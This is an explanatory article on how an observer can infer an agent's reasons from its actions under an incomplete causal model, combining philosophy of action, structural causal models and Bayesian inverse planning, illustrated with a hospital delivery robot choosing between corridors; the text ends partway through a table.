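# Inferring an agent's reasons from its actions with an incomplete causal model

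## Reasons, causes and what it means to act for a reason

Inferring an agent's reasons from its actions means working out why the agent did something when the main evidence is what it did. Courts do this when they decide whether a killing was murder, and everyone does it with friends and strangers. Philosophers of action ask what it means to explain an action by the agent's reasons. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built formal methods for parts of this task.

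The agent may also be an autonomous system, such as a robot or a program that chooses its own steps. Suppose an observer sees everything the system does and has a causal model, an account of what causes what, that includes how reasons lead to actions. The observer knows that this model is incomplete. Which reasons did the system act for, and how much can the observer establish about them from the system's actions and the model?

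A hospital robot is carrying medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It can take a short corridor or a long one, and this afternoon it takes the long one. The short corridor is full of people, so the robot may be avoiding the crowd. It is also visiting hours, when a hospital rule bars robots from the short corridor, so the robot may be following the rule. Its movements look the same either way. To say why the robot took the long corridor, an observer first needs to know what it means for the robot to act for one of these reasons rather than the other.

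### Three kinds of reason

A porter pushes a trolley down the long corridor because he thinks a bed blocks the short one. In fact, a nurse moved the bed an hour ago. The short corridor's floor is wet and slippery, but he does not know that.

A porter takes the long way because he believes a bed is blocking the short corridor. There is no bed, but the short corridor's floor is slippery. The slippery floor is a normative reason for taking the long way, which means that it counts in favour of doing so. The porter's motivating reason is that a bed blocks the short corridor. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acted, whether or not it was a good one. Neither reason explains what he did, because the wet floor played no part in his decision and there was no bed. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believed a bed was in the way.

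The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an action, reasons that motivate it and reasons that explain it. Its main example is Othello's killing of Desdemona. Nothing justifies the killing. Othello is motivated by her supposed infidelity, which he thinks justifies it, and his belief that she is unfaithful explains why he kills her. In ordinary life, the same fact often plays more than one of these roles. Alvarez (2008) imagines someone who eats more spinach because they need iron. Their need for iron both favours eating the spinach and motivates them to eat it.

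Philosophers use these words in different ways. Hieronymi (2011) points out in *Reasons for Action* that Michael Smith uses "motivating reason" for psychological facts that explain an action, while many others use it for the considerations the agent had in view. She thinks the two need separate names, as in the case of Erin, who leaves a room because she thinks a meeting has ended. Erin takes the end of the meeting to favour leaving. If her belief were what counted in favour of leaving, correcting it would not improve her information about what she had reason to do, but it plainly would.

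An agent can act on a true belief without the corresponding fact explaining the act. Phillips (2021), in *From the agent's point of view*, describes Liz, who needs a Jersey cow and goes to Hereford market because she thinks it sells them. It does, but she thinks so because a friend told her about Hertford and she later mixed up the towns. Her belief explains why she goes, but the fact that Hereford sells Jerseys does not. The robot could be in the same position if people fill the short corridor today but its map marks the corridor as full because of yesterday's crowd. An observer who checks only that the corridor is crowded and that the robot's behaviour suits a crowd has not shown that today's crowd influenced that behaviour.

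### Davidson's challenge

In the 1950s many philosophers held that reasons are not causes. They thought a reason makes an action intelligible by showing how it fits the agent's purposes and the local rules and customs. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm. Once we learn that a turn is coming up and that drivers signal turns this way, we understand the movement as a signal.

Donald Davidson objected in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He grants that reasons make actions intelligible, but argues that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without that reason being why he did it. Melden's driver knows he ought to signal and knows how, but he might still have raised his arm to wave at a friend. In another of Davidson's cases, someone poisons Charles, wanting to spare him pain and also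 wanting him out of the way. Each motive makes the poisoning intelligible, and the poisoner himself may be wrong about which of them made him do it. So saying that he did it because he wanted to spare Charles pain has to mean more than that this motive makes the poisoning intelligible.

Davidson's account has two conditions. First, a "primary reason" why an agent performed an action A under a description d consists of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under d, has that property. Pro attitudes include wanting, valuing and feeling bound by duty. Second, the primary reason is the cause of the action. The poisoner has two primary reasons, and he acted on the one that caused the poisoning.

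A reason explains an action only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. These are descriptions of a single action, but his wish for light is his reason for turning on the light, not for alerting the prowler. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, shows that causation by itself cannot draw such distinctions. Suppose someone walks to the library to borrow a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. If the whole walk is on the sunny side, it is a single event that both desires helped to cause, yet the wish to avoid ice is not a reason for going to the library. Asarnow concludes that a mental state must both cause the event and make sense of it under the relevant description. Similarly, the robot's delivery task explains why it goes to the ward, and the crowd or the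 rule explains why it goes the long way round.

According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson's main argument for the causal condition is that there is no real alternative. That argument is only as strong as the case against the alternatives. Even so, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, Davidson was mainly responsible for restoring causalism as the dominant view.

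Davidson thought we can know that a reason caused an action without knowing any law that predicts actions from reasons, just as we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A claim that one event caused another implies that some law covers the pair, but the law may describe them in quite different terms. If a hurricane causes a catastrophe, nobody expects meteorology to contain a law about hurricanes and catastrophes. The laws behind actions might be neurological or chemical. Davidson also thought that a theory for predicting actions from reasons would need to measure the relative force of competing beliefs and desires, which a list of the agent's reasons does not do. The causal answer therefore gives an observer a fact to look for, but no exact generalisations, stated in terms of reasons, to help find it.

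### Objections to the causal answer

Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty for his view. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally or for any reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviance can also occur outside the agent. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death.

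Causalists want to require that the belief and desire cause the action "in the right way". David Armstrong tried to spell this out for the outer part of the causal chain by requiring events to unfold roughly as they did in the agent's practical reasoning. This handles the case of the pigs but not that of the climber, and Davidson despaired of saying how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

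Speaks sets out two replies. The modest one leaves it to empirical science to say what the right way is, as a causal theory of perception might leave it to science to say how an object must cause an experience of it. The more ambitious reply treats simple bodily movements and their distant effects separately. A simple movement is non-deviant if the agent keeps guiding it throughout, which the climber does not do. A distant effect is non-deviant if it follows the agent's plan. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would drop the causal theory and base an account of action on control alone. The matter is still open. In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, accepted for publication in 2025, Chen looks for help in motor representations, the states that direct bodily movement.

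Deviant causal chains show that causation by a fitting belief and desire is not sufficient for acting for a reason. This is a weaker objection to the causal account than their fame suggests, because Davidson claimed in his 1963 paper only that such causation is necessary. A theory must still explain what makes one of the poisoner's two motives the one acted on.

Elizabeth Anscombe raised a deeper objection by denying that intentions are causes. In *Intention* (1957), she described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. In her central example, a man pumps water into a house from a supply that someone has poisoned. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the household. For Anscombe, his intention is the order in which each of these descriptions gives the means to the next, not a separate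 event that causes his arm to move. (Some formal models of action likewise have no separate variable for intentions.) The man also knows what he is doing, and why, without observing himself, whereas people ordinarily learn about causes by observation.

In 1963, Davidson accepted part of this. He held that "the intention with which" someone acts names no state or event, and that the belief and the pro attitude cause the action. He later changed his mind about intention, because a person can intend to build a squirrel house and never start, and such an intention must be a state of some kind. On self-knowledge, he replied that one can know a particular causal claim without induction from many cases, and that people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, as Charles's poisoner may be. Speaks finds this reply incomplete because it shows that the two kinds of knowledge are compatible but does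 not explain how anyone could know a causal relation without observing it. This is a fair objection about how agents know their own reasons, but it has less force against the causal account when someone else is watching the action, since an observer has to rely on evidence anyway.

Other philosophers argued that reasons cannot be causes, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause.

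Hieronymi offers a newer account that takes no side on causation. She says that to explain an action done for reasons is to cite a complex fact: the agent took certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, in doing so came to intend the act, and carried out that intention. This meets Davidson's challenge, because the considerations that settled the question are the ones the agent acted on. It also rules out deviant cases, since the climber never settled the question of whether to act. A causalist will reply that the account now depends entirely on the terms "settled" and "carried out". If the porter knew about both the crowd and the rule, the account doesn't explain what makes it true that the crowd settled the question for him and the rule did not. Hieronymi grants that she leaves these notions unanalysed, and presents her account as a form that more ambitious theories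 could fill in. A causal theory is one way of filling it in, and with such a theory an observer at least knows what kind of evidence would bear on which consideration settled the question.

### Reasons in an artificial system

All of these accounts began with humans, who have beliefs and desires if anything does, but whether a delivery robot has them is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory that explains intentional action by the agent's mental states and events, but it also reports the view that beings incapable of intentional action can be genuine agents. We can make the question about the robot precise in two ways without first deciding whether it has a mind.

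One approach is to look for an internal state that functions as a reason. Such a state represents a consideration, and the process that selects actions takes it as an input and responds as the consideration warrants, given the system's goals. Suppose a robot stores an expected delay for each corridor, which rises when the corridor is crowded, and a flag that marks the short corridor as closed during visiting hours. A planning routine reads both and picks a route. Davidson's question then becomes a question about mechanism, namely which stored item made the routine pick the long corridor this afternoon.

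Deviant chains also occur in machines. Suppose that tracking so many people overloads the robot's processor, the planning routine misses its deadline, and a fallback routine sends the robot down the long corridor by default. The state that registers the crowd has caused the action that a crowd favours. But the robot did not take the crowd into account when choosing its route, so avoiding the crowd was not its reason, just as safety was not the climber's.

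The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a quite different account of beliefs and desires, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He held that a system has them if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of situations. No separate inner state has to correspond to each belief. To make such a prediction, one works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting what an object will do from its physics or from its design, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the set hour. A person playing chess against a computer adopts the intentional stance, since nobody can trace the program's code in the middle of a game.

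Dennett held that these attributions pick out real patterns in behaviour, so he did not regard them as useful fictions. But he accepted that two different sets of attributions might fit an agent about equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Suppose that avoiding crowds and obeying the rule would lead the robot to take different routes in some situation, such as an empty corridor during visiting hours. Dennett and someone who looks for internal states would then both accept that one attribution is better. If the two led to the same route in every possible situation, Dennett would see nothing left to discover, but someone who looks for internal states would still want to know which stored item the planning routine had used.

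The standard worry about Dennett's position is that a system can behave well for the wrong sort of internal reason. A robot that looked up its route in a vast table, with one entry for every situation, would be as predictable as a robot that weighs delays, so under the intentional stance both would have the same reasons. Dennett answered that nobody could build a table that covered a rich environment. That is plausible for conversation or chess, but much less so for a machine that chooses between two corridors. Whether such a machine weighs delays or looks up its route seems to be a real question.

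### Seeing, setting and what would have happened

To ask which internal state or outside fact made the robot take the long corridor is to ask what depends on what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a standard notation for such questions. A structural causal model consists of variables, a function that sets each variable from its causes, and probabilities for the influences that the model leaves out. Three variables, each either 1 or 0, are enough to show how it works:

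- V is 1 during visiting hours. Half of the robot's trips fall in visiting hours.
- C is 1 when people crowd the short corridor. C takes the value of V, except that on one trip in five some unmodelled influence reverses it.
- L is 1 when the robot takes the long corridor. In this model L = V: the robot follows the rule and ignores the crowd.

In an example of 100 trips, 50 fall in visiting hours, and the corridor is crowded on 40 of those. It is also crowded on 10 of the other 50. An observer who only watches therefore sees 50 crowded trips, and the robot goes the long way on 40 of them. The probability of the long corridor given a crowd, P(L = 1 | C = 1), is 0.8. Given an empty corridor, it is 0.2. Visiting hours set the route and the crowd is only a sign of them, but the robot seems to this observer to avoid crowds.

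An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, the observer could send volunteers to fill the short corridor on every trip, which is written do(C = 1). The constant 1 then replaces the function for C in the model, and the other functions stay the same. Visiting hours still cover half the trips, so P(L = 1 | do(C = 1)) is 0.5. If the observer keeps the corridor empty on every trip instead, P(L = 1 | do(C = 0)) is also 0.5. The two probabilities are equal because the crowd has no influence on the route in this model, even though seeing a crowd changes what the observer should expect of the robot.

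A counterfactual concerns one particular trip. For example, the corridor was crowded this afternoon and the robot took the long way, and the observer wants to know what it would have done if the corridor had been empty. Pearl's procedure has three steps. First, the observer uses what happened to revise the probabilities of the unmodelled influences. Since L was 1 and L = V, it must have been visiting hours. Second, the observer sets C to 0 and leaves everything else as it was. Third, the observer recomputes L, which is certain to be 1, so the robot would still have taken the long way. The same change to C gave a probability of 0.5 in the previous paragraph because that was a forecast for a trip the observer knew nothing more about. If the robot's function had been L = C, the robot would have taken the short way when the corridor was empty.

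Counterfactuals of this kind give Davidson's "because" a meaning that an observer can test, though they do not match it exactly. Suppose the robot takes the long corridor if either the crowd or the rule is present. When both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so by a simple counterfactual test neither mattered. Formal measures of which reason made the difference exist for such cases. The counterfactuals also fail to rule out deviant causal chains. The robot that weighs the delay and the robot whose overloaded processor falls back on a default route both satisfy L = C. Each would have taken the short corridor had it been empty, and in this model every question about V, C and L has the same answer for both. They differ in what happens between C and L, where the model has no variable.

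## Stating the problem: what is observed, what is modelled, what is missing

What an observer can find out about the robot's reasons depends on which variables the observer's model contains, how the robot behaves, how much of that behaviour the observer has seen, and what kind of answer the observer wants.

### The robot and its graph

From here on, the hospital robot has a new pair of candidate reasons. It still chooses between a short corridor and a long one on its way to the ward. The short corridor runs past patients' rooms, and the robot's motors are loud enough to wake people. The long corridor runs past a charging point. One afternoon, while the patients are asleep and the battery is low, the robot takes the long corridor. It may have done so for the sake of quiet for the patients (Q), for access to the charger (C), or for both. (The letter C no longer stands for a crowd.)

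A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In a graph of acting for reasons, arrows run from circumstances to beliefs, from beliefs and ends to reasons, and from reasons to actions. For the robot, the variables are:

- S is 1 if the patients along the short corridor are asleep, and B is 1 if the battery is low. These are the circumstances.
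- S′ and B′ are the robot's beliefs about S and B, meaning the values it has stored. When its information is good, S′ = S and B′ = B.
- q and c are the robot's ends: the weight it gives to quiet and the weight it gives to reaching a charger.
- Q = q × S′ and C = c × B′ measure how strongly each reason favours the long corridor. Quiet has no force for a robot that takes everyone to be awake, or for one that gives quiet no weight.
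- L is 1 if the robot takes the long corridor, which it does when Q + C is greater than 1. The 1 stands for the cost of the extra distance.

If quiet was the robot's motivating reason on a trip, Q was one of the causes of L on that trip. In a deviant causal chain like the overloaded processor's, S would influence L without passing through Q.

Researchers have built models with this structure. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulate pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. A walker's lasting preferences determine which kind of place the walker wants on a given trip. That desire and the walker's beliefs about which places are open determine the goal, which determines the path. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) derives an agent's preferences from its motivating reasons and a "weighing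 relation" that compares combinations of reasons. Adding Q to C and comparing the sum with the penalty for distance is a very simple weighing relation.

Different weights give robots that act for different reasons. Here are the routes of four of them, assuming that their beliefs are correct:

| Robot | q | c | Awake, battery full | Asleep, battery full | Awake, battery low | Asleep, battery low |
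|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet only | 2 | 0 | short | long | short | long |
| Charger only | 0 | 2 | short | short | long | long |
| Either reason is enough | 2 | 2 | short | long | long | long |
| Both reasons needed | 0.8 | 0.8 | short | short | short | long |

All four take the long corridor when the patients are asleep and the battery is low, so this afternoon's trip fits every row. The observer's problem is to infer the robot's reasons from its actions and an incomplete version of this graph.

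### Three strengths of perfect observation

The statement that an observer sees everything the robot does could mean, at its weakest, that the observer has one complete history of the robot's trips. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), which studies how a program can infer another agent's goal, similarly defines a full observation sequence as one that contains every action of the plan the agent carried out.

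Even a complete history covers only situations that have come up. Suppose the robot has worked only in the mornings, with a full battery and the patients awake, and late in the afternoons, with a low battery and the patients asleep. Its history then covers only the first and last columns of the table, where the four robots act the same way, so more such days would not help tell them apart. Doering and colleagues make the general point that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

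A stronger kind of observation gives the agent's whole policy in one environment. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Here the observer knows the policy for every situation that can arise in this hospital, including those that have not arisen yet. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume their observer knows this much about a human. Watching further would teach this observer nothing, because it can already predict every action.

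If the battery is sometimes low while patients are awake, and sometimes full while they are asleep, the robot's policy fills the whole table and we can tell the four robots apart. But in some environments, two circumstances always occur together. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) studied two artificial agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one of its two corridors. The floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. One agent had trained only in mazes like these, while the other had also trained in mazes with the floors swapped. When the pill was on the left, each agent went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. The researchers then placed the pill independently of the floor. The agent with the varied training still went left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996,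 but the figure for the other agent fell to 0.536 because it had been following the floor.

A policy for one environment also leaves out what the agent would do if its actions had different consequences. Suppose the short corridor has a ramp that strains a weak battery. A robot that wants the charger and a robot that avoids the ramp could then have the same policy in this hospital, taking the long corridor whenever the battery is low. If someone moved the charger to the foot of the ramp, only the robot that wants the charger would have a reason to switch corridors.

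The strongest kind of observation is what Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, call a "policy oracle", a function that takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow. An observer with this oracle knows how the robot would behave with the charger moved, with the ramp removed, or in a hospital where nobody sleeps.

What an intervention shows about an agent's reasons depends on whether the agent can adapt to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will go left. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese on a single trial, the mouse will go right as usual. The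 secret change tests what the mouse's present rule responds to, while the lasting change tests whether the mouse has that rule because it leads to the cheese. Similarly, a robot that does not know the charger has moved may drive to the old place, which is no evidence that it never wanted to charge.

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a robot whose policy is fixed after training is generally not an agent, but the robot together with its training process is one, because retraining it in a different hospital would produce a different policy. Access to the charger may therefore be the robot's reason for taking the long corridor, or it may only be the reason training produced a robot that takes it.

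Even the policy oracle does not show what happens inside the robot, so it cannot distinguish a robot that weighs reasons from one that looks up its route. The oracle is also limited to interventions on variables in the observer's model. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a change in the set of variables is not naturally an intervention. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, likewise treat agency as relative to the "frame" that a model's variables define. Perfect observation therefore does not make up for an incomplete model, because if the observer has never thought of the ramp, "every possible intervention" does not include removing it.

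### Five gaps in the observer's model

The mildest gap is not knowing how strong the influences are. The observer has drawn every arrow correctly and knows that only sleeping patients and a low battery affect the route, but does not know q and c. In Dietrich and List's terms, the observer knows the possible reasons but lacks the weighing relation. More varied observations help, but only up to a point. If c is 0, every value of q above 1 produces the same routes, so the observer cannot tell q = 2 from q = 5 even with the full table. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a set of values. Here q is partially identified, so the observer can tell that quiet alone can change the robot's route, but not how much extra distance the robot would accept for quiet.

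The model may also lack a reason. Suppose that on many afternoons the robot carries glass vials, and that the long corridor has the smoother floor. Protecting the vials is then a reason to go the long way, but the observer's graph has no node for it. Because the patients sleep in the afternoon, an observer who must divide the credit between Q and C may give it to quiet. When the patients are awake and the battery is full, the observer's model predicts the short corridor whatever the weights, so a long trip shows that something is missing. If the robot carries vials only while the patients are asleep, the observer gets no such evidence. The framework that Doering and colleagues apply to walkers has the same limit, because it has six kinds of desire and 24 possible goals and cannot discover any others.

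The observer's graph can also include all the reasons but omit information that the robot receives. Say the nurses can message the robot when a patient has had a bad night and is sleeping late. One morning such a message arrives and the robot takes the long corridor. The observer doesn't know about the messages and thinks the robot judges whether patients are asleep by the clock alone. Even if the observer is right about both of the robot's weights, it sets S′ to 0, wrongly concludes that quiet had no force on this trip, and attributes the choice to the charger.

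The problem is worse if the unrecorded input is connected with something the observer does record. After a bad night the staff may have been too busy to plug the robot in, so its battery is low on the mornings when the message arrives. Low batteries and long trips then go together even if the robot gives the charger no weight, because the bad night is a common cause of both. Doering and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that their model omits no common causes. They can do this because they built the simulated world, but an observer in a hospital has to defend the assumption.

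In other cases the model includes every variable but has an arrow wrong. Suppose the observer takes the battery level from a log that the robot writes when it reaches the ward. The long corridor uses more power, and the robot drives past the charger without stopping, so long trips end with low readings. From this pattern the observer draws an arrow from the battery to the route, when the true arrow runs from the route to the reading. More trips like these would strengthen the mistaken belief. It would count against the belief if the observer fitted a full battery before some trips and the robot still went the long way.

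Finally, the robot's model of its surroundings may differ from the observer's. Last week the hospital moved the charger to the pharmacy, but the robot's map still shows it in the long corridor, so the robot goes that way to charge. An observer who reasons from the true layout rules out C because the long corridor has no charger, although C is the correct answer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, represent this with two structural causal models, one for the environment and one for the agent's world model. The agent chooses what is best according to its world model. They call an agent "grounded" in an environment if the two models agree on the effects of each decision there. A robot can be grounded in the hospital it knows and still be wrong about what would happen if the hospital changed.

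An observer who is wrong about an agent's world model can infer the opposite of its real goal. The essay *Goal-directedness* considers a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. The wasp's behaviour fits the goal of ending up in the trap better than the goal of collecting sugar, but only if we assume that the wasp knows what the trap is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) collected people's explanations of one walker's route past some places to eat. People suggested that he did not know that one donut shop was open, that he wrongly believed a noodle shop was open, or that he preferred a different donut shop.

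Several methods assume that this gap does not exist. To infer intentions from behaviour, Ward and colleagues assume that the agent and the observer share one model of the environment. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* allows the observer's model to be incomplete but assumes that the agent's is complete. Neither assumption fits a robot with an out-of-date map. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent able to do well under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model. Their proof covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that matter to its success. A delivery robot that has worked in only one building has not shown that it can do well under such a range.

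An observer can face several of these gaps at once. An observer who knows that q and c are uncertain can allow for a range of values. A backwards arrow or an old map is more dangerous, because the observer usually does not know about it. Such an unknown error is called misspecification, and knowing only that the model is incomplete does not tell the observer where to look for it.

### Four kinds of answer

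"Why did the robot take the long corridor?" can be a request for any of four things:

- A probability for each reason. For instance, the observer might give 0.7 to quiet and 0.5 to the charger. These can add up to more than 1 because both reasons may have moved the robot.
- A set of reasons that the evidence has not ruled out, with no ranking among them.
- A prediction of what the robot will do in new situations. A hospital that is considering using the robot at night needs this.
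- A verdict on one past act. An inquiry into why this afternoon's medicine arrived late needs to know what moved the robot on that trip.

An observer can give one reason a high probability without having ruled out any other. Suppose the observer considers only the quiet-only robot and the charger-only robot and, because of what the makers have said, starts out 90% confident that the robot is the quiet-only one. Either robot was certain to take the long corridor this afternoon, so the trip favours neither and the observer stays at 90%. An observer who started at 10% stays at 10%. Their disagreement comes entirely from the starting probabilities that a Bayesian calculation combines with the evidence. For both observers, the set of reasons not ruled out still contains Q and C. Reporting only this set avoids depending on the starting probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on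 the more likely reason. Neither the probabilities nor the set will cover the glass vials unless the observer has left room for "something else".

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict everything an agent does without knowing its reasons. They prove that any ends fit the agent's policy when paired with a suitable planner, the rule by which the agent turns ends into a policy. A robot that wants to wake the patients, but always picks the route that serves this aim worst, would take the same corridors as the quiet-only robot. Most people would reject this description at once, relying on an assumption about the robot's competence that they cannot get from its actions alone.

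Knowing the robot's reason does not guarantee a prediction either. Suppose the observer has established that the robot chooses its route only to keep noise down, and tonight the nurses have shut the doors of the patients' rooms for the first time. The robot will take the short corridor if it believes that closed doors keep out the noise of its motors, and the long way if it does not. The observer cannot predict the route without knowing whether the robot believes this. Bellot and colleagues define a modest standard for prediction called weak predictability, which is met when the observer can rule out at least one decision because the agent must regard some other decision as better. They show that even this can fail in a changed environment when the observer has seen both how well each outcome serves the agent and the effects of all its decisions in the original environment.

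An observer who knows the probability of each route under every intervention may still be unable to determine why an agent chose its route on a particular past trip. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) treats seeing, doing and imagining as three separate levels of causal question. A counterfactual about a single trip belongs to the third level.

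Two more robots show the difference. Before every trip, each makes a random choice equivalent to a coin toss that the observer cannot see. The first takes the long corridor on heads and the short one on tails, whether the patients are asleep or awake. The second, which is admittedly contrived, takes the long corridor if the coin lands heads and the patients are asleep, or if it lands tails and they are awake. Otherwise it takes the short one. Both robots take the long corridor on half their trips when the patients are asleep and on half when they are awake, whether the patients wake by themselves or someone wakes them, so no experiment on the patients could distinguish the two robots. This afternoon the patients were asleep and both robots took the long corridor. Had the patients been awake, the first robot would still have taken the long corridor, but the second would have taken the short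 one.

Correctly identifying the robot's reason on one trip does not settle the other questions. Suppose the robot's internal log shows that its planning routine checked the battery this afternoon, found it low, and chose the long corridor without checking whether anyone was asleep. Then its reason on that trip was access to the charger. But the charger-only robot and the robot for which either reason is enough could both have produced this log entry, and they will take different corridors tomorrow if the battery is full and the patients are asleep.

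## Inverse planning: from actions back to goals and beliefs

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions by working backwards through a model of how it plans. For the robot, this model is a planner, a rule that turns its goals and beliefs into actions. An observer who has the planner can calculate how likely each possible set of goals was to produce the trips the robot made, without looking inside the robot. The observer then assigns more probability to the goals that made those trips likely and less to the others.

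### From a prior to a posterior

The observer first lists hypotheses about the robot's goals and beliefs and assigns each a prior probability, meaning its probability before the observer has seen any trips. Suppose the list contains only the quiet-only robot (q = 2, c = 0) and the charger-only robot (q = 0, c = 2), each with a prior of 0.5. For now, the observer assumes the robot's beliefs are correct.

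Next comes the planner. Computer scientists usually write an agent's ends as a reward function, a numerical statement of what the agent wants. Here the long corridor is worth Q + C − 1 to the robot and the short corridor is worth 0. The robots in the earlier table always took the corridor with the higher value, but real agents slip, so most inverse planning uses a planner that only tends to choose the best action. If V(a) is the value of action a, the usual formula is:

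P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / the sum of exp(β × V(a′)) over every available action a′

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x, where e is about 2.718, so an action's probability relative to the alternatives rises exponentially with its value. This formula is called the softmax or Boltzmann rule, and an agent that follows it is called noisily rational.

The rationality parameter β sets how closely the agent's actions follow the values. With two corridors, the odds of taking the long one are exp(β × the difference in value). For the quiet-only robot, the difference is 2 − 1 = 1 when the patients are asleep. If β is 0, the robot takes each corridor half the time, regardless of the values. If β is 1.39, the odds are 4 to 1 and the robot takes the long corridor with probability 0.8. If β is 5, the probability is 0.993. The formula also makes a mistake rarer the more value it would lose. At β = 1.39,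 the robot for which either reason is enough takes the long corridor with probability 0.985 when both reasons are present, because the difference in value is then 3.

When an agent acts in a sequence of steps, the value of a step has to include what comes after it. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) define this value as the negative of the estimated cost of the best plan that begins with the step, so lower-cost plans are more probable.

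The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of all the observed trips if that hypothesis is true. If slips on different trips are unrelated, the observer can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual trips under that hypothesis. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer then multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all the products. The results are the posterior probabilities, which add up to 1.

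This afternoon the patients were asleep and the battery was low, so with β = 1.39 the long corridor had a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses. Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each, so each posterior is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. After ten such afternoons, each product is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ and each posterior is still 0.5. Even a thousand would leave the posteriors unchanged, as would a few short trips, which are equally likely under both hypotheses.

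Now suppose the robot sets out one morning with a low battery while the patients are awake. The charger-only robot still takes the long corridor with probability 0.8, but the quiet-only robot now does so with probability only 0.2. If the robot takes the long corridor, the products are 0.4 and 0.1, and the posterior for the charger-only robot rises to 0.8. A second long trip on such a morning raises it to 0.94, and a third to 0.98. If the robot then takes the short corridor once, the posterior drops back to 0.94.

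How fast the observer learns depends on β. At β = 1.39, each long trip on such a morning multiplies the odds in favour of the charger by 4. At β = 5 it multiplies them by 148, so an observer who mistakes a careless robot for a careful one will treat a slip as much stronger evidence than it is. At β = 0 the observer learns nothing about the robot's goals from its trips.

The observer can use the same numbers to predict the route on a morning with a low battery and awake patients. After seeing only the afternoon trips, the observer averages over the two hypotheses and gives the long route a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. After one long trip on such a morning, the probability of a long trip on the next such morning is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

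An observer can also learn from slips how much the robot wants something. If the robot always takes the better corridor, no observations can distinguish q = 2 from q = 5. A noisily rational robot with q = 2, a full battery and sleeping patients takes the short corridor on about 20 trips in 100, but with q = 5 it does so on fewer than 1 in 100. This inference depends heavily on the exponential formula. An observer who assumed that the robot slips equally often whatever is at stake would learn nothing about q from the same trips.

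### Goals and beliefs together

Suppose the robot takes the long corridor on a morning when its battery is full and the patients are awake. If its beliefs are correct, neither hypothesis gives it a reason to, and the planner can only treat the trip as a slip. Another possibility is that the robot wrongly believes the patients are asleep. If the observer gives this a prior probability of 0.1, there are four combinations to compare:

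| Ends | Belief about the patients | Prior | P(long) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet only | awake (correct) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Quiet only | asleep (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Charger only | awake (correct) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Charger only | asleep (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

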